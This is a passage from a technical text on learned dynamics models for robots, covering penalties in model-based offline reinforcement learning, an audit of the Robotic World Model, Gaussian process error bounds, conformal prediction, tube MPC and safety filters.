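2. If no single reward is larger than r_max in size, the total future reward is at most r_max / (1 − γ). A one-step error of size d can therefore inflate the predicted total by at most γ d r_max / (1 − γ).
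3. If u is never smaller than d, setting λ to γ r_max / (1 − γ) subtracts at least this much at every step.

This worst-case penalty can be large. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99. The error d ranges from 0, when the predicted and true distributions of next states are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. An uncertainty of only 0.01 would then subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost as much as the maximum reward of 1.

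The proof also needs an upper bound on the model's error, which is hard to get for a real robot. Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that their networks predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods of this kind more often use the disagreement among the models in an ensemble. Neither estimate is a true upper bound, so in practice the penalty makes exploitation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

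MOReL sets a hard limit instead. If any two networks in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated robot enters a state it can never leave, where every reward is strongly negative. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

The cost of MOReL's caution depends on how soon the best policy would enter unfamiliar states. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

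2 r_max / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unfamiliar state. With the same values of r_max and γ, this limit is 1.3 if T is 500. If T is 10, it is 181, close to the largest possible difference of 200, so it guarantees almost nothing. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method using only the recordings can do much better.

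The choice of recordings strongly affected the results in their experiments. A simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 after training on data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 after training on the same amount of data from random commands.

### Auditing the Robotic World Model

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) tested the Robotic World Model from prediction error to walking. Singh rebuilt its dynamics model for the quadruped ANYmal D and checked that the rebuild's outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. He then trained 101 versions on the 200 seconds of simulated trotting from the original release. He also trained policies inside 33 learned simulators, including the released model and altered copies of it.

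He tested the policies in a separate physics model of the robot that he built in MuJoCo. The original paper's policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there. He set the criteria for most of the main comparisons before taking the measurements.

The first comparison was between one-step training and training on the model's own eight-step rollouts. Singh also removed the smallest 30% of the weights from trained models and measured how much of their advantage over a forecast of "no change" remained. Both tests used episodes left out of training:

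| Steps predicted | Time | Error after one-step training, relative to rollout training | Advantage kept after removing 30% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.90 | 90% |
| 24 | 0.48 s | 1.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 2 s | 2.0 | 39% |
| 368 | 7.4 s | 5.0 | −41% |

Rollout training did better on all ten episodes at 368 steps, but slightly worse at one step, where it lost on six of the ten. An engineer who checked only one-step predictions would have picked the worse training method and considered the smaller network nearly harmless.

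Part of the reason is that some models amplify their own errors. In models trained to predict a single step, a small error grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 3.4 in two seconds. In models trained on eight-step rollouts, it shrank to about 0.4 of its size. But the released model also amplifies small errors and still predicts well, so this growth rate alone does not show whether a model is good.

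Next, Singh tested the uncertainty estimate that RWM-U uses for its penalty. After 100 steps, the disagreement between the released model's five output networks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was good at showing which predictions were worse. But it greatly underestimated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model.

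Tuning λ could correct the penalty for a constant shortfall, but this one grows during a rollout. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. One cause of the shortfall is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters. Another is that the released code feeds their average prediction back to all of them, which keeps their predicted trajectories from diverging. Feeding each network its own predictions instead raised the coverage to 33%. The released model may have trained on these same episodes, so its results on new data could be worse.

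### From prediction to walking

In a first trial, Singh trained policies in three of his rebuilt models. The policies' predicted total rewards were between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released model. In the MuJoCo test, all three policies fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of episodes.

Distribution shift and exploitation both seem to have contributed. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original paper's policy. The recordings contained no falls, and the rebuilt models predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes, so the policies could earn high rewards for motions that would have toppled the robot. These three models had no uncertainty penalty, but adding one did not solve the problem. One policy trained with the penalty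 stood still, and another fell every time.

Singh then generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, including falls and random motion, and trained new models from scratch. One predicted held-out MuJoCo data better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when he ran the original policy in it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released model. In another new model, policy training shortened the imagined episodes from 228 steps to one, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking and the policy learned to end each episode. Singh found that he had scaled the states differently from the original work and trained for too short a time, so these failures are weak evidence of what 6 million transitions could achieve.

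His last experiment avoided those mistakes by training the released model a little further on MuJoCo data. He made 18 copies, with between 5 and 320 extra training steps, and trained two or three policies in each. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released model did, one and eight steps ahead, but 13 gave failing policies.

Singh measured walking with a score on which standing still earns 0.069 and the policy from the original work earns 0.942. A copy of the model failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15. At the original learning rate, all eight copies with 20 or 80 extra steps failed. The three copies with the lowest one-step prediction error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

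Singh concentrated his tests near the point where policies stopped walking, so the 13 failures don't estimate how often further training ruins a model. Only two of the 18 copies had a lower 100-step error than the released model. That error doesn't clearly explain the failures, though, because its rank correlation with walking was only 0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.65).

Singh does not know why the copies failed. Further training may have increased the disagreement between the output networks, so that the penalty made walking harder to learn, but he has not tested this.

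### Why the original policies walked

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, only in simulation. Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained policies that controlled a real ANYmal D and Unitree G1 humanoid. According to the ETH Zurich project page, RWM-U performed about as well on hardware as strong model-free methods, and it outperformed methods trained in a simulator once its model had some real data.

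These successes are direct evidence that the approach can work, and the audit doesn't contradict them. Policies trained in the released model also walked in Singh's MuJoCo test, even though the model had not been trained on data from that test. In a larger test after the first trial, the policies fell in 37% of episodes, but Singh could run only 500 policy updates, compared with the 2,500 that Li and colleagues list.

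Li and colleagues also had much better data than Singh. They pretrained on 6 million transitions, collected with policies trained under varied dynamics, while Singh's rebuilt models learned from about 8,000 transitions of flawless trotting. Li and colleagues ended an episode when the robot's body touched the ground and trained the model to predict this contact, so that a simulated fall would reduce the policy's future reward. They too found learning from scratch difficult for walking robots, though their manipulation tasks did not need pretraining.

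The hardware results show that a well-trained model can produce a good policy. The audit gives reason to doubt that we can identify such a model by its prediction error, especially after someone has changed it.

### Checks before deployment

Engineers can use prediction error to reject poor models, provided they measure it over many steps on whole episodes left out of training. Among the 57 models trained for Singh's main comparison, those with a lower one-step error tended to have a higher 100-step error. The eight-step error predicted the 100-step error much better, but neither the one-step nor the eight-step error predicted which copies would produce walking policies.

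The most promising quick check was to run a trusted policy inside the learned simulator and compare its performance there with its performance in physics. Two measurements from this test, the disagreement between the output networks and how closely the policy followed its commands, ranked the released model and its 18 copies by walking with correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. But the test may only detect how far a copy has moved from the released model, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

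Alarms meant to detect bad predictions during a rollout did not work. A score based on whether the predicted joint angles matched the predicted joint speeds was no better than chance at detecting when a prediction had become less accurate than assuming no change. A model can predict angles and speeds that are consistent with each other but still wrong.

Recordings should include falls and recoveries so that engineers can check whether the model predicts them. If these would damage the robot, a team can collect them in a physics simulator. Singh tested eight falls of the released model's own policy, and even that model, given the true history, predicted none of them.

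Engineers should test the policy in a separate physics simulator before trying it on the robot, and repeat the test whenever they retrain the model. The test has to measure task performance as well as stability. In one of Singh's experiments, the robot never fell under policies from the two most damaged simulators because it stood still, and those simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine under the original reward.

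## What can be guaranteed when the learned model is only approximately right?

A controller can keep a robot stable and within its limits without an exact model if engineers can bound the model's error and design for the worst error within that bound. For linear plants, they can do this with the small-gain condition. Similar methods exist for learned nonlinear models, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that can't be proved from recorded data alone.

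### Noise, ignorance and calibration

Suppose gusts push a drone with a force that varies by 0.2 N. More flights will measure this variation more precisely but won't reduce it, because it is *noise* in the plant. If the drone has never flown faster than 10 m/s, its drag at 15 m/s is uncertain only because there is no data, and a few fast flights could measure it. A controller must allow for both kinds of uncertainty, but only the second is a reason to collect more data.

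An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly and still get the size of the errors wrong. If the true errors are 1, 2 and 3 cm and the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 cm, the ranking is perfect. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the more familiar of two plans, but an arm that keeps only 0.3 cm away from a wall may hit it. Singh's audit found this pattern in the Robotic World Model's ensemble. An estimate is *calibrated* if its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, and a safety guarantee requires intervals at least that wide.

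### When a Gaussian process's error bound holds

A Gaussian process gives a mean prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input x. A safety proof needs a *probabilistic uniform error bound*, which *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) defines as a limit on the error that holds across the whole input range with probability at least 1 − δ. A common form is

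|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x at once

The bound has to hold for every x at once because of model exploitation: an optimiser could find the few inputs where it fails.

Engineers can calculate a valid β if the true function f belongs to the family of functions that can be built from the kernel and its *norm* in that family is at most a known number B. The norm grows as the function's variations get larger and sharper, and a function with a jump has no finite norm. With the friction kernel used earlier, 0.25 exp(−(v − v')²/2), a single smooth bump 0.5 N·m high has a norm of 1.

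Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, split the bound into two parts:

error ≤ B σ̃(x) + noise term

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation with noise removed. It is large where data is missing, while the noise term covers measurement errors. Many earlier bounds multiply all of σ by one factor, which overstates the effect of noise in unexplored regions. The engineer has to supply the kernel, B and a limit on the noise.

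The Gaussian process fitted earlier to three friction measurements has the wrong kernel, because Coulomb friction jumps at zero speed and no function in the kernel's family can jump. At −0.1 rad/s, the model predicts 0.24 ± 0.19 N·m, but the true friction is −0.27 N·m, more than 2.6 standard deviations away. The predicted uncertainty is fairly small because −0.1 rad/s is close to the measurement at 0.5 rad/s. Putting sgn(q') in the nominal model and learning only the smooth remainder would avoid the problem.

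In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on a simulated system whose missing term was the square of a velocity. With squared-exponential kernels, the mean prediction explained 91% of the variation, but intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained about 34%. A kernel that allows rougher functions predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained 74.5% of outcomes. An accurate mean prediction is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are right.

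### Who supplies the bound?

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a plant. They studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on the real plant and try only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2, which voids the guarantee.

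In the experiments in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), restoring a proven β kept the algorithm safe when B was valid, but an invalid B led to significant safety violations. The paper also notes that if B is huge, the algorithm can get stuck because it cannot certify any new setting as safe.

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates B from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm designed to overestimate it. Such proofs still need assumptions about the function, because a finite set of samples cannot rule out a narrow spike between them.

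The kernel's settings, such as its length scale, raise a similar problem. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the typical practice of fitting them to the data and then holding them fixed while calculating the bound. This practice ignores uncertainty in the fit. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) accounts for that uncertainty with a confidence region for the settings.

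A Bayesian bound does not need B because it assumes that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior. Its probability is therefore an average over all the plants that the prior could produce, not a guarantee for the particular plant being controlled. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds when the application needs a robust safety guarantee.

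Fiedler and colleagues propose an assumption that is easier to judge. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of input and the noise never exceeds m. A single measurement y at x₁ then guarantees

|f(x) − y| ≤ L |x − x₁| + m

If the measured friction is 0.45 N·m at 1 rad/s, L is 0.3 N·m per rad/s and m is 0.05 N·m, the friction at 1.5 rad/s must be between 0.25 and 0.65 N·m. An engineer can derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. The jump in friction at zero speed violates the limit set by L too, but an engineer is more likely to notice this than a violated limit on an abstract norm.

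### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If the intervals are too narrow, an engineer can widen them. Tonini and colleagues set aside validation data and scale σ until the intervals contain at least 95% of it. If the errors were normally distributed, raising the coverage from 34% to 95% would require intervals about 4.5 times as wide. But a single scale factor corrects only the average coverage, so the intervals can still be too narrow near zero speed and too wide elsewhere.

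*Conformal prediction* recalibrates the model with a guarantee, without assuming a kernel or a particular error distribution. For each of 99 held-out samples, it divides the size of the prediction error by the model's σ. Let c be the 95th smallest of these ratios. For a new sample, the interval μ ± cσ contains the outcome with a probability of at least 95%, because the new ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

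Here the bound comes from held-out data, on the assumption that the samples are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Feedback control can violate this assumption. Consecutive measurements from a moving robot resemble each other, so 99 samples from one run may contain little independent information. The controller also uses the model's predictions to decide where the robot goes next, so the new samples depend on the model's errors. Giving the controller wider intervals can therefore change where the robot goes and cause distribution shift.

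The engineer can instead treat each run as a single sample, recording 99 runs under a fixed controller, taking the largest ratio from each, and again choosing the 95th smallest of those 99 values. If all the runs, including the new one, are exchangeable, the resulting intervals cover every step of the new run with 95% probability. However, this method requires many runs, and the engineer must record new ones whenever the controller changes.

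Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the intervals after a miss, when the actual outcome falls outside the interval, and narrow them after a success. They can control the long-run share of misses without assuming exchangeability, but they don't guarantee that the next prediction will be a success, so a miss could still occur when the robot is beside a wall.

### Tube MPC

Once an engineer has a bound, MPC can treat the model error as a disturbance of limited size. Consider a plant with one state variable:

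x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

where x⁺ is the next state and x must stay between −1 and 1. The controller doesn't know w, so it plans with z⁺ = 0.5z + u. If the robot applies the planned commands, the difference e = x − z follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + w

Starting from zero, the error is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. It never exceeds 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the plan keeps z within 0.8, the real state stays within its limits. This method is called *tube MPC*, after the tube around the plan that contains every possible real trajectory.

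Feedback can narrow the tube. If the robot applies u − 0.4e instead of u, the error follows e⁺ = 0.1e + w and stays within about 0.11, so the plan can use the range up to 0.89. The plan must reserve 0.044 of the available command for this correction. Feedback is essential for an unstable plant such as x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, because the error would otherwise grow without limit.

The bound on w can include both ignorance and noise. Suppose the true coefficient of x is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and gusts add at most 0.05. While x is within its limits, the wrong coefficient also contributes at most 0.05, so the total is at most 0.1. For a linear model with matrix errors ΔA and ΔB, Schoellig and colleagues give the general form

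w̃ = ΔA x + ΔB u + w

The engineer must supply limits on the matrix errors and the outside disturbance. The guarantee holds for any errors and disturbance within those limits, but not beyond them.

### Chance constraints

Tube MPC prepares for the worst disturbance at every step, even if such a sequence is very unlikely. A *chance constraint* instead requires the state to stay within a limit with a chosen probability p. For a limit aᵀx ≤ b, the plan must satisfy

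aᵀμ ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(p) √(aᵀ Σ a)

where μ and Σ are the predicted mean and covariance of the state, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p under a normal distribution.

In the one-variable plant, let w be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance of x around the plan follows P⁺ = 0.25P + 0.0025 and levels off at about 0.0033, which is a standard deviation of 0.058. The plan must stay below 0.905 to keep x below 1 with 95% probability, and below 0.82 for 99.9%. These probabilities apply to each step separately, so a plan that stays at the 95% limit for 100 steps can lead to about five violations.

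The guarantee assumes that the predicted distribution is right. With a Gaussian process, the variance comes from the model, so an overconfident model makes the safety margin too small.

Predicting the variance over several steps is difficult because the model's input is itself uncertain after the first step. A *Taylor approximation* replaces the model with a straight line around the mean. Suppose a force equals the square of the speed, and the speed is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The Taylor approximation gives the force a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while the correct values are 1.25 and 1.125. *Moment matching* calculates the mean and variance of a Gaussian process's prediction exactly for a normally distributed input. It then treats the prediction as normally distributed, which is an approximation.

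Badakis, Lazar and Tóth (2026), in *Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation*, compared these methods on a Crazyflie quadcopter. Their *sparse* Gaussian processes summarise the training data with a few representative points, and tracking stopped improving beyond four points for each process. The controller planned 12 steps, or 0.24 s, ahead and had 20 ms to calculate and send each command. The table shows simulated flights along a figure eight:

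| Controller | Position error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 230 mm | 8.5 ms |
| Moment matching, variance optimised with the plan | 34 mm | 113.6 ms |
| Taylor, variance optimised with the plan | 35 mm | 17.3 ms |
| Moment matching, precomputed variance | 33 mm | 6.5 ms |
| Taylor, precomputed variance | 33 mm | 2.5 ms |

The precomputed versions calculate the variance from the latest plan and hold it fixed during the next optimisation. The four learned controllers in the table also use a faster solver, which rewrites the problem as a short series of quadratic programs. A standard nonlinear solver took 539 ms with moment matching and full variance optimisation.

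In the real flights, a small screw attached to the drone changed its mass and balance. Moment matching with precomputed variance reduced the horizontal error from 156 to 85 mm and took 2.9 ms per command. The standard solver reduced the error to 87 mm and took 5.2 ms per command.

The Gaussian processes were trained on real flights along the same path, so the hardware result is weak evidence about unfamiliar motions. The choice of variance method barely changed the tracking error in simulation. The experiments show that a controller can use predicted variance at 50 Hz, but Badakis and colleagues do not report how often the drone broke a limit, so the experiments don't test whether the stated probabilities are correct.

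### Lyapunov and Lipschitz arguments for neural networks

A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall everywhere except at the target, the robot approaches the target. With a bounded model error, V might fall only while the robot is far enough from the target. The robot then settles in a region around the target, and this region is smaller when the model error is smaller.

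*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) applies this argument to a quadrotor that lands with the help of a neural network. Close to the ground, air from the rotors increases lift. Existing formulas describe this effect in steady flow, but the flow under a landing drone is usually unsteady. The network predicts the missing force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands.

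The motor commands depend on the predicted force, but the predicted force also depends on the motor commands. The controller handles this by putting the previous command into the network to calculate the next one. With the drone's state held fixed, repeating the calculation leads to a single answer if

‖B₀⁻¹‖ L < 1

where B₀ converts motor commands into thrust and torques, and ‖B₀⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which its inverse can stretch a vector. L is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit change in its input.

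*Spectral normalisation* keeps L below a chosen value during training by rescaling the network's weight matrices. The network alternates these matrices with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function never increases the distance between two inputs, so L is at most the product of the matrices' largest stretching factors. If two matrices have factors of 3 and 4, L is at most 12, and rescaling each to a factor of 1 lowers the limit to 1.

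For the stability proof, let e be the position error and define s = e' + Λe. After the controller cancels the predicted force, the remaining motion follows

m s' + K s = ε

where m is the drone's mass and ε is the error in the predicted force. Take V = ½ m |s|². Suppose ε never exceeds ε_m in size, and the command changes by at most ρ|s| between steps. Then

V' ≤ −(K − Lρ) |s|² + ε_m |s|

V falls whenever |s| is larger than ε_m / (K − Lρ), and the position error shrinks exponentially to at most

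ε_m / [Λ (K − Lρ)]

When K and Λ are matrices, the formula uses their smallest eigenvalues. For example, a force error of 0.3 N would give a limit of 5 cm if K − Lρ = 3 N·s/m and Λ = 2 per second.

Shi and colleagues trained the landing network on about six minutes of manual flight with a 1.47 kg drone. Compared with the same type of controller without the learned force, it removed a height error of 0.13 m at landing and cut sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, a network trained on additional flights reduced the height error from 0.153 m with the same baseline to 0.027 m. A linear model reduced the height error but not enough to land the drone. Without spectral normalisation, the controller could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash.

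The guarantee depends on ε_m, which Shi and colleagues assume is bounded rather than calculate from data. They cite evidence that networks often generalise well to inputs resembling their training data. Spectral normalisation cannot provide this bound, because it limits how quickly the network's prediction changes but not how quickly the real aerodynamic force changes. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020), which learns the forces between drones flying close together, also assumes a bounded approximation error.

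A Gaussian process can provide a formula for the missing bound. Tonini and colleagues choose commands that satisfy

∇V · (Ax + Bu + μ(x)) + β σ(x) |∇V| ≤ −λV

This makes V fall even if the model is wrong by βσ in the worst direction. The engineer still has to supply a suitable kernel and norm bound. When no available command satisfies the condition, the controller can violate it at a penalty, and the guarantee does not cover those steps. Tonini and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

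### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each command before it reaches the robot and changes the command only if it would lead the robot to violate a constraint. The original command can come from any source, including a learned policy without a guarantee, but the filter's own model still needs a valid error bound.

The filter must check more than whether the current state is collision-free, because the robot may already be unable to stop in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it is 5 m from a wall, no command can prevent a collision. The filter must keep the car in a *control-invariant set*, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set.

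Hamilton–Jacobi *reachability* calculates the largest safe set in advance. It starts from the forbidden states and works backwards to find every state from which the robot cannot avoid them. This usually requires a grid over the whole state space. With 100 grid points per variable, the single-joint arm needs 10,000 points and a seven-joint arm needs 10²⁸.

A *control barrier function* b(x) describes a safe set as the states where b is at least zero. For the car, b could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. A common condition is

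b(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α) b(x)

with α between 0 and 1. In the one-variable plant, take b = 1 − x for the upper limit and α = 0.5. At x = 0.8, the next state can be at most 0.9. Leaving 0.1 for the disturbance gives 0.5x + u ≤ 0.8, or u ≤ 0.4. If the policy outputs 0.3, the filter leaves it alone, and if the policy outputs 0.7, the filter reduces it to 0.4. This takes little computation, but a valid b is hard to find for most nonlinear robots, and it usually covers only part of the largest safe set.

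A *predictive safety filter* searches for a backup trajectory that starts with the proposed command and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller is safe. For the car, this trajectory could be a stop before the wall. If no such trajectory exists, the filter changes the command by the smallest amount that makes one possible. It doesn't need a large safe set calculated in advance, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

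Schoellig and colleagues recommend reachability when the robot has few state variables, barrier functions when an engineer can construct one, and predictive filters when the robot has enough computing power. All three have versions that account for any disturbance within a given bound. If the engineer sets that bound too low, the filter can let an unsafe command through.

### Is the caution worth it?

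Worst-case margins can restrict a robot too much for it to be useful. In the one-variable example, the tube takes up a fifth of the permitted range. If the disturbance could reach 0.5, the tube would fill the whole range, and the only permitted plan would be to stay at zero. Schoellig and colleagues acknowledge that robust confidence regions are often hard to obtain or too conservative in practice.

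More data can tighten the bounds. If more recordings reduce the uncertainty in the plant's coefficient from ±0.05 to ±0.01, the bound on w falls from 0.1 to 0.06, and the plan can use the range up to 0.88 instead of 0.8. Even with a perfect model, gusts would still limit the plan to 0.9.

Teutsch and colleagues tested this in simulation on a one-variable plant with an unknown wavy term. They measured the share of 1,000 test states in which the controller could find a command that met the safety constraint under the error bound. The share grew with more data, and after 1,000 samples control performance was close to that achieved with an exact model. With the same data, an older, widely used bound allowed commands in substantially fewer states, so it was stricter than the data required. But the controller was given the kernel and B in advance, and an engineer would have to justify both choices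 for a real robot.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also notes that bounds calculated from the observed data are typically less conservative than those fixed beforehand, and that a controller can refine them as new data arrives.

Schoellig and colleagues also used their Gaussian process model of the wavy road in MPC. The simulated car broke its speed limit when the controller left no margin for uncertainty. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but raised the control cost. Filling the gap in the road data lowered the control cost again, and the car stayed within the speed limit.

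The error bound for a Gaussian process model depends on its posterior variance. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) analyses how the training data determines that variance. With common kernels, a measurement mainly reduces the variance nearby, so the robot has to collect data safely in high-variance states to tighten the bound there. A cautious controller, however, avoids those states. Tonini and colleagues let the safe region expand gradually as the variance falls. This process cannot start if the first bound is so wide that no informative command is safe.

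More data also doesn't correct a wrong kernel. Once the kernel's settings are fixed, σ(x) depends on where the robot took measurements but not on the values it measured. σ(x) therefore shrinks as measurements are added, whether or not the predictions improve, and the controller can reduce its safety margin while the error remains.
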